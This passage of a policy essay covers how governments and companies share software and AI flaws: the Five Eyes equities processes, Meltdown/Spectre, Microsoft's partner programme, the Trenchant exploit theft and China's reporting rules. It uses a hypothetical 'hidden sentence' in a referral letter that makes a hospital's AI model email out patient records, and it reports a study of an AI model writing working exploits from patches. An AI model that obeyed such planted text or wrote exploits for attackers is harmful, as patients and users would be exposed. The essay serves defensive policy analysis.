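Agencies can also have a defensive reason to keep a flaw secret. Levy said that Britain might withhold a flaw if disclosure would make the product's users less safe. Canada may postpone telling a maker if it judges that the maker cannot act on the information responsibly. These provisions could matter a good deal for AI. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so a public warning about a flaw may help attackers more than users.

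### When an ally has already decided

According to SecurityWeek, the British and American processes each exempt flaws that the other country has shared. This is consistent with the American exemption for flaws that foreign governments supply under a memorandum of understanding.

In a hypothetical case, the NSA finds a flaw in software that runs hospital scanners, and the American board votes to withhold it. The NSA then shares the flaw with GCHQ, which can use it against its own targets. The British board does not discuss the flaw because an ally has already considered the matter. British hospitals stay exposed because of a vote in which no British official took part. The American board's criteria concerning allies cover only diplomatic damage.

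The same thing can happen in reverse, although Britain's criteria include the risk to allies. Everyone else would be worse off if Australia or Canada found the flaw, because both countries put their own people's safety first in their published rules and do not promise to consider an ally's.

The exemption encourages allies to share flaws, but it changes less than it might seem to. Even without it, originator control would stop GCHQ from telling the maker without American consent. If a British review favoured disclosure, Britain would still have to ask Washington for permission.

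Even so, the Canadian rule looks better. Canada reviews flaws whether its analysts discovered them or "otherwise obtained" them, and treats an ally's earlier assessment as one consideration among several. The board could then ask the ally to reconsider. It could also look for ways to protect Canadian government systems and critical infrastructure without revealing the flaw, which the framework specifically allows. The review adds one item to a meeting's agenda, and it means somebody has at least asked what the flaw could do to Canadians.

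Informal contact may fill some of the gap between Britain and America. Hannigan said that the GCHQ staff who examine flaws discuss them with their NSA colleagues, so a British view could reach the Americans before they decide. But those conversations are between technical specialists at the two intelligence agencies and don't include health services. Gaudion wants the US government's yearly report to Congress to highlight flaws the government withholds because of agreements with foreign partners. That would at least show how common the problem is.

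### From an agency's discovery to a hospital

Suppose that a GCHQ analyst discovers the hidden-sentence flaw in the model that sorts the hospitals' referral letters.

The first issue is whether the equities process applies. Britain's covers flaws "found in technology", while Canada's covers only flaws that let an unauthorised user get access to a system in a way that affects its information. The hidden sentence meets Canada's definition because it lets a stranger obtain patient records. A jailbreak that a paying customer types into a chatbot might not, because the customer is allowed to use the system and the jailbreak need not cause any data loss. SecurityWeek reports that the NCSC keeps flaws reported by outside researchers out of Britain's process, so the hidden sentence would have skipped it if one of them had reported it to the centre.

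If the British board chooses disclosure, GCHQ tells the developer. It can also send its partners a classified report straight away, which the Australian Signals Directorate can use to check the ministries it protects. But the person who runs computers at a hospital in Adelaide probably has no security clearance and so cannot read it.

If GCHQ wrote a tearline, the Australians can forward one sentence that afternoon: "Do not let this model send email while it reads outside letters." If it did not, they have to ask GCHQ to approve a version for hospitals, and GCHQ may have to ask another country whose intelligence helped it find the flaw. Each request might take only hours, but the hospital is exposed the whole time. The remedy is to write the tearline together with the first report.

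If the British board instead withholds the flaw, the Australians may receive it as a tool for spying or may never hear of it. Under Australia's principles, when its agency withholds a flaw, the agency must do all it can to protect Australian systems, for example by publishing security advice that also blocks the attack. Advice based on a British secret would presumably still need British approval.

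In 2019, Britain's NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of some older Windows computers over a network without logging in. Microsoft thought it serious enough to issue patches even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. In *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Weaver (2019) offers three explanations for the disclosure. GCHQ may have found the flaw and reported it, used it until an adversary got hold of it, or caught an adversary using it. Weaver thinks all three would reflect well on GCHQ, and he urged the agency to say which was true.

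If the first explanation is right, hospitals in the other four countries probably lost nothing by waiting for Microsoft's patch. If either of the other two is right, an adversary already had the flaw, and an early private warning could have protected the hospitals while Microsoft was still working on the patch.

The patch became available in all five countries at the same time, and anyone could install it without a tearline. When a maker can fix the product quickly, telling the maker is the best way to warn an ally. Sharing between governments helps most when the fix is slow or incomplete, as it often is for AI models.

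### Peter Williams and Trenchant

All of these rules depend on the people with access keeping the secret. Peter Williams, an Australian, had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate before he joined Trenchant, an exploit-development unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. L3Harris formed Trenchant after buying two Australian companies, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, in 2018. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, reports that Trenchant has clients in many governments allied to the United States.

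In October 2025, Williams pleaded guilty in a Washington court to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes the stolen material as at least eight exploit components, which his employer was meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He used his access to the company's secure network to take them over about three years, from April 2022 to August 2025 according to Information Age. He approached a Russian broker under the name John Taylor and signed contracts.

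SecurityWeek reports that court documents suggest the buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian company that publicly offers tens of millions of dollars for ways to break into phones. US officials say the broker's clients include the Russian government. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the price as up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, an average of up to $500,000 for each of the eight.

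A judge sentenced Williams on 24 February 2026 to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. She also ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency and property, including a house, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The same day, the Treasury announced sanctions against the broker's network, Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) reported.

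It is much less clear what the buyers did with the tools. Jeanine Ferris Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said they "would have allowed Russia to access millions of digital devices", which describes the tools' potential reach but does not identify an attack. The harm is therefore much harder to assess than the harm from EternalBlue, which was visible on hospitals' locked screens. The public may never learn that a buyer has quietly used an exploit against a few phones.

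### What the theft suggests about small, vetted groups

Williams was the sort of person a restricted list is supposed to let in. He had worked inside an allied intelligence agency, and his employer trusted him enough to promote him to general manager while he was stealing from it. In Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, he attributes his decision to anxiety, burnout, years of depression and money troubles. Vetting can pick up some of these problems, but it works best on what is already true of a person at the time of the check.

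His seniority may also have kept him from being caught sooner. In a small group, the person who investigates a leak may well be one of the few people who could have caused it. According to SecurityWeek, he reportedly fired one of Trenchant's own developers, whom he blamed for leaking exploits for the Chrome browser.

The case is a reason to estimate the risk of a leak by counting people instead of countries. At CERT/CC's illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 per party, the chance of a leak among five governments is about 0.5%. If 200 people in those governments and their contractors can see the flaw, and each has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance rises to about 18%. Both the 200 and the 1 in 1,000 are guesses, and vetting ought to lower the second. Still, whether each country shows the file to five people or fifty may matter more than whether New Zealand is on the list.

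However, the case is not strong evidence against warning allies. Williams stole from the company that made the exploits, so he could have done the same if it had sold only to the US government. The Shadow Brokers' tools were also the NSA's own. As far as is publicly known, both leaks came from the side that produced the secret. But an ally's leak might be less likely to come to light, so two cases can't show which side is more dangerous.

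The working attacks Williams sold were also much more valuable than a warning. A broker pays for attacks that it expects to last. A flaw that the vendor will fix within 90 days is worth far less, and a tearline that only tells hospitals to switch off a feature is worth even less. That supports CERT/CC's preference for short embargoes, but a short embargo doesn't help much against a thief who keeps his access. Williams's thefts went on for about 40 months, long enough for thirteen consecutive 90-day embargoes, and he could have sold each new flaw before it was fixed.

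Hannigan had acknowledged part of this in 2017, when he said that the presence of insiders willing to leak "changes that risk calculation a bit". The change looks larger now, because an agency that withholds a flaw has to allow for theft from its suppliers as well as from its own staff. If the US government bought Trenchant's exploits under non-disclosure agreements, the exploits may have been exempt from review by the American board, which would then not have weighed that risk.

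### Limits on sharing since 2025

Governments also deliberately withhold intelligence. In July 2025, according to CBS News, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, ordered agencies not to share intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with any foreign government, including the other Five Eyes countries. In November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the story false.

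The clearest public statement came from the Netherlands, which is not a Five Eyes member. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they gave the Americans and sometimes withheld information.

None of these disputes was about software or AI flaws, and each concerned a particular subject, so they do not show that the partners have stopped warning one another about cyber attacks. The reported British decision is the most relevant, because Britain worried about what the recipient would do with the information. For the same reason, an ally might hesitate to tell a partner how to break into a widely used AI model if the partner's spies would be tempted to do so. A tearline would also help here, because it would give the partner's hospitals a defence while revealing very little that its spies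 could use.

### What the five countries say together about AI

The five countries' cyber agencies still speak together in public, and on 22 June 2026 their leaders published a joint statement on AI, addressed mainly to people who run organisations. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) expect the most advanced models to exceed what industry anticipates and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They also warned that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* reports that they told business leaders to make resilience a priority or face a growing disadvantage.

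The statement gives general advice and identifies no individual flaw, so a hospital can't tell from it which systems to disconnect first. That is understandable in a document every adversary can read, and the agencies may well be sharing details of specific flaws in private. But if the time between discovery and exploitation is shrinking, so is the time available to clear a warning with its originator.

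## Advance warning for selected companies: Meltdown, Spectre and Microsoft's partner programme

The Five Eyes agencies have standing agreements for sharing secrets between people with security clearances. When a flaw affects products from many companies, the engineers who have to fix it are usually bound only by a confidentiality agreement. Some may work for firms in countries that the United States treats as adversaries.

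### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means privately telling a product's maker about a flaw, and publishing the flaw only after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC has organised such cases for decades. The US government set it up in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet.

*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), submitted to the US Senate, describes how flaws are usually disclosed. Somebody finds a flaw and reports it to the product's maker or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The maker confirms the problem, develops and tests a fix, and then tells the public. Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, considered this "largely a solved problem" when there is one finder and one maker, but not when there are many makers.

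A disclosure deadline stops a vendor from putting off a fix indefinitely. Google Project Zero normally allows 90 days. But when a flaw affects many vendors' products, the slowest vendor may need much longer, and those that finish first will want to protect their customers straight away.

Somebody also has to decide who hears about the flaw, and in what order. Manion recommends following the supply chain, first telling the companies that make the flawed part and then those that build it into their products. In rare cases he would add large service providers, operators of critical infrastructure and emergency response teams. No authority draws up the list, so the finder usually picks the first few companies, and each of them picks which customers and suppliers to tell. A coordinator may leave out a company that refuses to wait for the others.

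An embargo can end early if a participant discloses the flaw, an outsider works it out, or attackers start using it. Preparing a fix can also reveal the flaw, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre.

### Meltdown and Spectre: who knew

To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. Meltdown and Spectre let an attacker's program use traces left by this early work to read data it should not see, such as passwords. Cloud computing was especially at risk because different customers share machines. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) describes a test in which an attack from one customer's virtual machine could read the memory of another customer's on the same computer.

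Google's Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about Meltdown and Spectre in June 2017. According to *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* (Nellis, 2018), AMD later told Congress that Google had extended the 90-day disclosure deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January. The final date was more than seven months after the first report.

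Each chipmaker kept its own list of companies to warn. Kim (2018), in *Testimony of Joyce Kim*, told senators that within 10 days Arm had informed the customers that design their own chips on its architecture, because only they could check their designs. In January 2018, when it had fixes ready for them, Arm told the customers that manufacture its finished designs. Intel first worked with a small core group, and later gave some computer makers and cloud companies the information they needed to install the defences.

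Separate notification lists left people out, even at Google, which had found the flaws. According to TechTarget (2018), Google's own incident response team didn't hear about them until 45 days after the chipmakers did, because of a miscommunication over who would tell the makers of operating systems.

The US government learned of the flaws later. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, names Lenovo and Alibaba among the companies that knew before the flaws became public. Lenovo confirmed that it had worked on the problem beforehand. The claim about Alibaba came from an unnamed source, and Alibaba's cloud unit would not say when it had learned of the flaws. Senator John Thune later said that Huawei had known too. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from news reports on 3 January,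 and a White House official said that the NSA had not known either. Thune said that only IBM reported contacting the US government before the flaws became public (MeriTalk, 2018).

The claim that the Chinese government knew rests on inference. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Senate witnesses also thought it likely, according to Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018). Alibaba called the idea that it had passed on information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo cited its non-disclosure agreement.

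Researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused the early notice. This is only mildly reassuring, because another Senate witness noted that nobody could tell whether an attacker had used the flaws. An intelligence service that read a few machines' memory in late 2017 would probably have left no evidence.

### How the embargo broke

The fix required large changes to Linux, an operating system whose developers work in public. Microsoft had put related changes into test versions of Windows in November and December. On 2 January 2018, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) described both sets of changes and the hardware flaw behind them. Google published its findings the next day, six days earlier than planned, because it thought growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

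This apparently required no inside source, although Intel called it a leak. Willison (2018), summarising an account in The Verge, considered the public Linux patches the biggest clue. He quoted an observer who noticed that one change looked like a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline".

Leaving out Lenovo or Huawei would therefore not have saved the embargo. The Linux developers had to be told in advance, since nobody else could fix Linux. A shorter embargo would have helped more, although the fixes would have been less complete at publication. Information had begun to appear in public in November, and Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this size.

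The early end cut the remaining preparation time from seven days to less than 24 hours, according to Black Hat's *Behind the Speculative Curtain* (2018), the description of a talk by people who had worked on the response. Microsoft, Google and Amazon soon said that their cloud customers were largely protected. Smaller companies were only starting to prepare. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, was still testing a fix on 19 January, and the technology chief of Joyent, another cloud provider, complained that others "had a six-month head start".

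Some of the fixes caused new problems. An Intel update made computers unstable, and one for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion blamed a lack of preparation time in some cases, but also the difficulty of changing how processors and operating systems work together.

### What the companies told Congress

A House committee asked seven companies to explain themselves. None had told US-CERT, the government's emergency response team, or CERT/CC before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* (2018). Google said it lets the makers of affected products decide whether to tell governments. Intel (2018) replied that it had planned to brief governments before 9 January and had seen no sign of attacks. It also argued that telling the operators of critical infrastructure would not have produced fixes faster and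 would have made a leak more likely.

Intel was probably right that a power company could not have helped redesign Linux, but somebody also had to advise the public, and US-CERT was unprepared to do so. Its first guidance linked to a notice stating that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and US-CERT later told people to install patches instead. A few days' warning might have prevented that mistake.

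At a Senate hearing in July 2018, which Intel declined to attend, Senator Bill Nelson called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Manion thought that the process had gone reasonably well but that the companies had been too secretive.

Manion also saw why a company might hesitate to warn a government. Governments are both customers and regulators, so a company that tells one may have to explain to the others why it didn't tell them. He suggested choosing governments that the company trusts to keep the embargo and to use the information only for defence. A company would struggle to check the second condition, since the same government may run an agency that wants new exploits. A warning could also come too late. Microsoft had a programme that gave approved governments five days' notice of its own disclosures, but Meltdown came out six days early, so a warning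 on that schedule would have arrived a day after the flaw became public.

Practice changed quickly, and when researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm briefed the Department of Homeland Security before publication and gave affected manufacturing customers about a month to prepare. Thune said several companies had told the government more than a month ahead.

For allied governments, Manion's most useful suggestion was a more formal network of national response teams that agree to common embargo rules. CERT/CC already shares some vulnerability reports with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, who can reach vendors it cannot. But all three have ties to their governments, and Manion warned that government involvement could discourage companies.

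### Microsoft's partner programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) regularly gives security companies technical details of vulnerabilities before Microsoft releases the patches. Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month, and customers take days or weeks to install them. With the details in advance, an antivirus company can block attacks from the day a patch is released, including on computers that do not yet have it.

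Microsoft requires partners to sign a non-disclosure agreement, build their own protections and not sell attack tools. They must also report within 30 days which flaws they covered and what their protections detected. Microsoft could use those reports to estimate how many attacks the programme stops, but no such estimate seems to be public, which makes it hard to weigh the programme's benefits against its leaks.

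Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025), a Bloomberg story, describes two earlier cases. In 2012 Microsoft accused Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, a Chinese member of the programme, of breaking its agreement by disclosing information that exposed a major Windows flaw. This is the strongest of the known cases because Microsoft named both the company and the breach. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign. Microsoft blamed the campaign on Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group, but its suspicion of the partners does not establish that they supplied the flaws.

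The third case involved SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a Vietnamese researcher, demonstrates the flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin |
| 24 June | Microsoft sends the first notices to partners |
| 3 July | Microsoft sends a second wave |
| 7 July | Microsoft sends a third wave, and sees the first attempts to exploit the flaws |
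| 8 July | Microsoft releases a patch, which hackers manage to get around |
| 18 July | Eye Security, a security company, spots attacks on a large scale |
| 20 August | Microsoft confirms that it has restricted some partners |

The attackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that they also tried to steal cryptographic keys that could let them return later, so a patch alone was not enough. Microsoft identified three groups based in China and linked two of them to the state.

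MAPP came under suspicion because attacks started before the patch. Experts told The Wire China (2025) that it was also highly unusual for several groups to attack at once. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, itself a MAPP member, said a leak from someone in the programme was the "likeliest scenario", according to Cyber Security News.

The dates leave doubt about whether the Chinese members leaked the details. Microsoft sent three waves of notices, 14 days, 5 days and 1 day before the patch, which suggests that it told its most trusted partners first. Under its current rules, ordinary partners get 24 hours' notice and experienced ones get five days. If the Chinese members were in the last wave, they received the details on the day the attacks began, and somebody would have had to build an exploit within hours. A leak from an earlier wave would fit the dates better, but the companies in those waves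 are not publicly known.

Attackers could also have learned of the flaw without a leak. The contest in May had already made it public that SharePoint contained a serious flaw, so somebody may have searched for it and found it. The large wave of attacks in mid-July can be explained without a leak, since attackers had by then had ten days to study the patch. Even if a partner did leak the flaw, the leak may explain only a small part of the damage.

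Microsoft investigated, but in August its spokesman David Cuddy would not discuss the findings and said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the suspected leaks and called for countries to work together on cybersecurity.

Microsoft nevertheless changed the rules in July. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the state, as China has since 2021, no longer receive sample attack code. Cuddy said that they would get a general written description when the patch came out, but the current rules give them general information six hours beforehand. They previously had at least 24 hours' notice. Microsoft also requires every applicant to declare any duty to report flaws to others.

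### How a patch reveals the flaw

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to find the lines that changed, then write an exploit for computers that still run the old version. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day, because the public has known about it for some number of days.

This used to take experts weeks. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws that the security company Mandiant studied in 2020. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much faster Anthropic's models could do it.

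They first gave the models 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Claude Mythos Preview could use 14 of them to crash the unpatched version, and it built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, develops its code in public, and these fixes had been visible for a median of 19 days before users received them. Publicly visible fixes also exposed Meltdown, but an attacker no longer needs an observant expert to notice them.

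Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The researchers gave Mythos Preview what any attacker would have on the day a patch is released, including the old and new program files and Microsoft's public notice. The model built eight exploits from 21 patches, at about $2,000 each, that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. It also crashed the system with 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated unlikely or less likely to be exploited, so a defender who relied on those ratings could easily have fixed the wrong flaws first.

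The tests covered only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran outside the full browser, and the Windows ones work only if the attacker already has some access to the machine. Real attackers must also find victims and avoid detection. This may be why Lbath and colleagues had not yet seen a noticeable change in the recorded time from disclosure to attack.

Defenders are still much slower than the model. Xiao and colleagues used Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, as a fairly fast example. It takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11.

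Faster exploit writing makes a leak more harmful, but most of the exposure comes from slow patching. Suppose a device gets a patch 11 days after its release, and an attacker needs 30 days to write an exploit, whether from the patch or from leaked details. The device is safe even if a partner leaks the details five days before the release. If the attacker needs only one day, the device is exposed for 10 days without a leak and 15 days with one. If partners got six hours' notice instead, a leak would add only six hours of exposure.

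The same numbers strengthen the case for warning trustworthy partners. An antivirus company that is ready on the day of the patch can protect its customers during those 10 days, which matters far more when attackers can exploit the flaw in that time. Governments are also trying to get flaws fixed sooner. Security Boulevard (2026) carried a report in May that US officials were considering cutting federal agencies' deadline for fixing critical flaws from two weeks to three days.

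### Size, legal duties and need to know

CERT/CC's record suggests that a fairly wide group can keep a secret. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only "a few" leaks by organisations the centre had told. Even ten leaks in 10,000 cases would be one per 1,000 cases. Because many cases involve several organisations, the rate per organisation would be below the 1 in 1,000 that CERT/CC uses as an illustration. Manion knew of no leaks by the US government's response teams, which makes Intel's decision not to warn them in advance look harder to defend.

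MAPP has a worse record than CERT/CC, with three known suspected leaks in about 160 monthly releases between 2012 and mid-2025, or roughly one for every 50. The comparison is rough, since only one of the three led to a public accusation against a named company, and most of CERT/CC's cases probably involved flaws of little interest to spies. Neither count includes leaks that nobody noticed. Still, a group that receives valuable Windows flaws every month is a more attractive target than an occasional group that breaks up after the fix, because an intelligence service can take its time to recruit or hack one member.

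A confidentiality agreement also gives little protection when the law requires a member to break it. Microsoft can expel the company, but the company may fear its own government more. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, welcomed the new limits because Chinese members "have to respond to incentives from the government". Judging members by their legal duties is practical because Microsoft can read the law, whereas it cannot easily tell which firms are loyal. But the test is incomplete, because the DPtech case and the suspicions about Meltdown both came before China's 2021 law, and a state can pressure a company without a statute. The rule also penalises firms that have done nothing wrong and may delay protection for their customers.

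Giving members different amounts of detail can reduce these drawbacks. Arm's designers needed to understand the flaw, while its manufacturing customers needed only a finished fix. Withholding detail from security companies is harder, because it is difficult to write a rule that blocks an attack without knowing what the attack looks like. A Chinese antivirus company with six hours' notice and a general description will probably protect its customers less well on the first day. Microsoft has in effect accepted this weaker protection to prevent working attack code from reaching the Chinese state.

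A restriction can also keep useful information from members who need it. Anthropic's selected partners for Mythos Preview belong to a group called Project Glasswing. By May 2026 the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws for over 50 members, according to Security Boulevard. Anthropic initially barred the members' security teams from sharing what they found, but changed the policy that month. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed may protect the first company's customers, but another company that uses the same code cannot start its own fix until somebody tells it about the flaw.

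## Reporting flaws to the state: China's 2021 rules and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Chinese security companies that lost access to Microsoft's sample attack code in 2025 operate in a country that requires companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. The European Union has also required companies to report flaws since September 2026, with a shorter deadline but in far fewer cases. Under either law, a company that is told about a flaw in its products may have to report it to a government.

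### What the Chinese rules require

China's rules on flaws in "network products", which include hardware and software, took effect on 1 September 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarises them for a law firm's clients. A company that provides a product must check a suspected flaw immediately, fix it promptly and report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It must also tell the maker of any faulty component. A company that refuses to correct a breach risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000).

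China's rules encourage but do not require outsiders who find a flaw in someone else's product to report it to the state. This makes little practical difference, because a finder will usually tell the maker, who must then report it within two days.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether companies that merely use a product must report its flaws. Duan and Xie list no such duty for them, but Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the two-day deadline also applies to network operators. This matters for any foreign company with an office in China, since it may learn of flaws in a lot of software it did not make.

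Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has acted unless the authorities approve, and they may not release attack tools at all. During "major national events" they need permission to publish flaws from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Article 9(7), the most important restriction for foreign governments, bans giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* lists it among the main points. A researcher in Shanghai who found the hidden-sentence flaw could therefore warn the model's American developer, but not the hospitals that use the model, Britain's cyber agency or CERT/CC.

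### How reports reach the security services

A filing must include the flaw's technical characteristics, likely harm and reach, according to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. These details are enough to explain how the flaw works, but they may not include a working example. The report then goes from MIIT's database to a centre under the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team.

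In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the reports go next. CNCERT/CC runs its own database and shares reports with partner organisations, which are supposed to use them to protect their customers. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem.

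The MSS also collects flaws independently of the 2021 rules, through a separate database it runs, the CNNVD. The database has 151 supporting companies that must submit a minimum number of flaws each year. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these quotas total at least 1,955 flaws, 141 of them critical, and think the MSS almost certainly assesses the submissions for use in attacks.

Their account of the route is convincing, but they could not observe what information passes through it. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in to MIIT's database, so the researchers worked from membership lists, procurement documents and help pages. They also see a defensive benefit if Chinese security companies can read the reports and block attacks before a patch exists.

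Makers of the affected products seem to benefit less. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If MIIT had been passing reports to the makers, they should have released patches, and the flaws should then have appeared in the database. One foreign company that reported flaws in its own products said it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in them.

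### Log4Shell

China's rules had been in force for less than three months when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging component. An attacker could run code on a machine by getting a program that used Log4j to log a particular line of text. The dates come from *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts.

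| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | The engineer emails the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind Log4j, with a working example |
| 26 November | China's two-day deadline passes |
| 29 November | Apache starts reviewing a fix in public |
| 1 December | Somebody uses the flaw for the first known time, apparently to test the engineer's example |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts about the flaw on WeChat |
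| 10 December | Apache releases the fix |
| 13 December | Alibaba tells MIIT |

On 22 December Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended a threat-information sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud and would reconsider after six months. Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) adds that MIIT had first heard of the flaw from a third party.

The rules allowed Alibaba to tell Apache, since a finder may contact a foreign maker. Its apparent offence was not telling the ministry, MIIT. Even that is uncertain, because the two-day deadline covered Alibaba's own products that contained Log4j, and the Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm why MIIT had acted. MIIT sent the board a statement calling Alibaba's discovery and report "worthy of recognition", but did not answer the board's question about a penalty.

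If Alibaba had met the deadline, MIIT would have known about Log4Shell 13 days before the public did. Nobody can say what the Chinese state would have done with that time. The board examined classified and public information and found no confirmed use of the flaw by Chinese or other state hackers before 9 December. News of the flaw probably leaked the way Meltdown did, because BoundaryX appears to have studied a test version that Apache had posted publicly.

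The lasting damage may be to how future flaws are reported. The board thought Alibaba's engineer had acted responsibly, and worried that a penalty would discourage others from doing the same. A Chinese company that finds a similar flaw now has a strong reason to tell the ministry at least as early as it tells the maker.

### Chinese use of zero-days since 2021

In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the new rules. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) concluded that fears of a Chinese stockpile had probably come true. Cary and Del Rosso were more cautious, noting that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

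Other American assessments support the same conclusion but do not prove it. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises Congress, states as fact that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future (2023), a security company, thinks China's policy on flaws has "likely" helped state hacking groups share exploits with one another.

The strongest evidence that the MSS exploits reported flaws predates the 2021 rules. In 2017 Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the MSS's database was slow to publish serious flaws, probably because Chinese hackers were using them. The MSS later removed the historical data from its website. The delays suggest that the agency was willing to misuse reports when they were still voluntary, which makes the effect of the 2021 rules harder to isolate. China had also stopped its researchers from travelling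 to foreign hacking contests in 2017, which could have increased the supply of flaws, and Microsoft may have become better at spotting attacks.

No public case seems to link a particular attack to a report that a company filed under the 2021 rules, but an ally can still reasonably be cautious, given the MSS's access and record.

### Reporting AI flaws in China

China now has a national database for AI flaws. The first companies chosen to support it were announced on 22 September 2026 at a security conference in Chongqing, according to Sina's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026). Sina Finance's *360首批入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库优秀技术支撑单位* (2026) says the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) selected 360, a large security company, for its work in finding and reporting AI flaws. Since the Ministry of State Security (MSS) runs the CNNVD, reports to the new database presumably reach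 the MSS directly.

No published rule seems to oblige AI developers to report flaws to the CNNVD's AI database. The CNNVD's ordinary supporting companies have quotas, and those in the top tier must report 35 flaws a year, including five critical ones. It is not publicly known whether companies supporting the AI database have similar quotas.

The 2021 rules may apply as well. They cover software, so a company that sells an AI product in China probably has two days to tell MIIT about an ordinary code flaw in it. The hidden-sentence flaw would probably count too, since it exposes data. It is less certain that a jailbreak would count, for the same reason that it fits awkwardly into the American and Canadian equities processes.

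AI also greatly increases the number of ordinary software flaws a Chinese company might know about. *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), from the Chinese AI developer Z.ai's security arm, Z.ai Security, lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, of which 2,383 have yet to be published. The list is longer than the combined yearly minimum for the CNNVD's 151 supporting companies. Keeping flaws private until a fix exists is normal practice, and Z.ai has no clear duty to file flaws in other people's products. But the two-day rule would apply if its own products contain the affected code. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 2,383 the state already has.

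### What the EU requires

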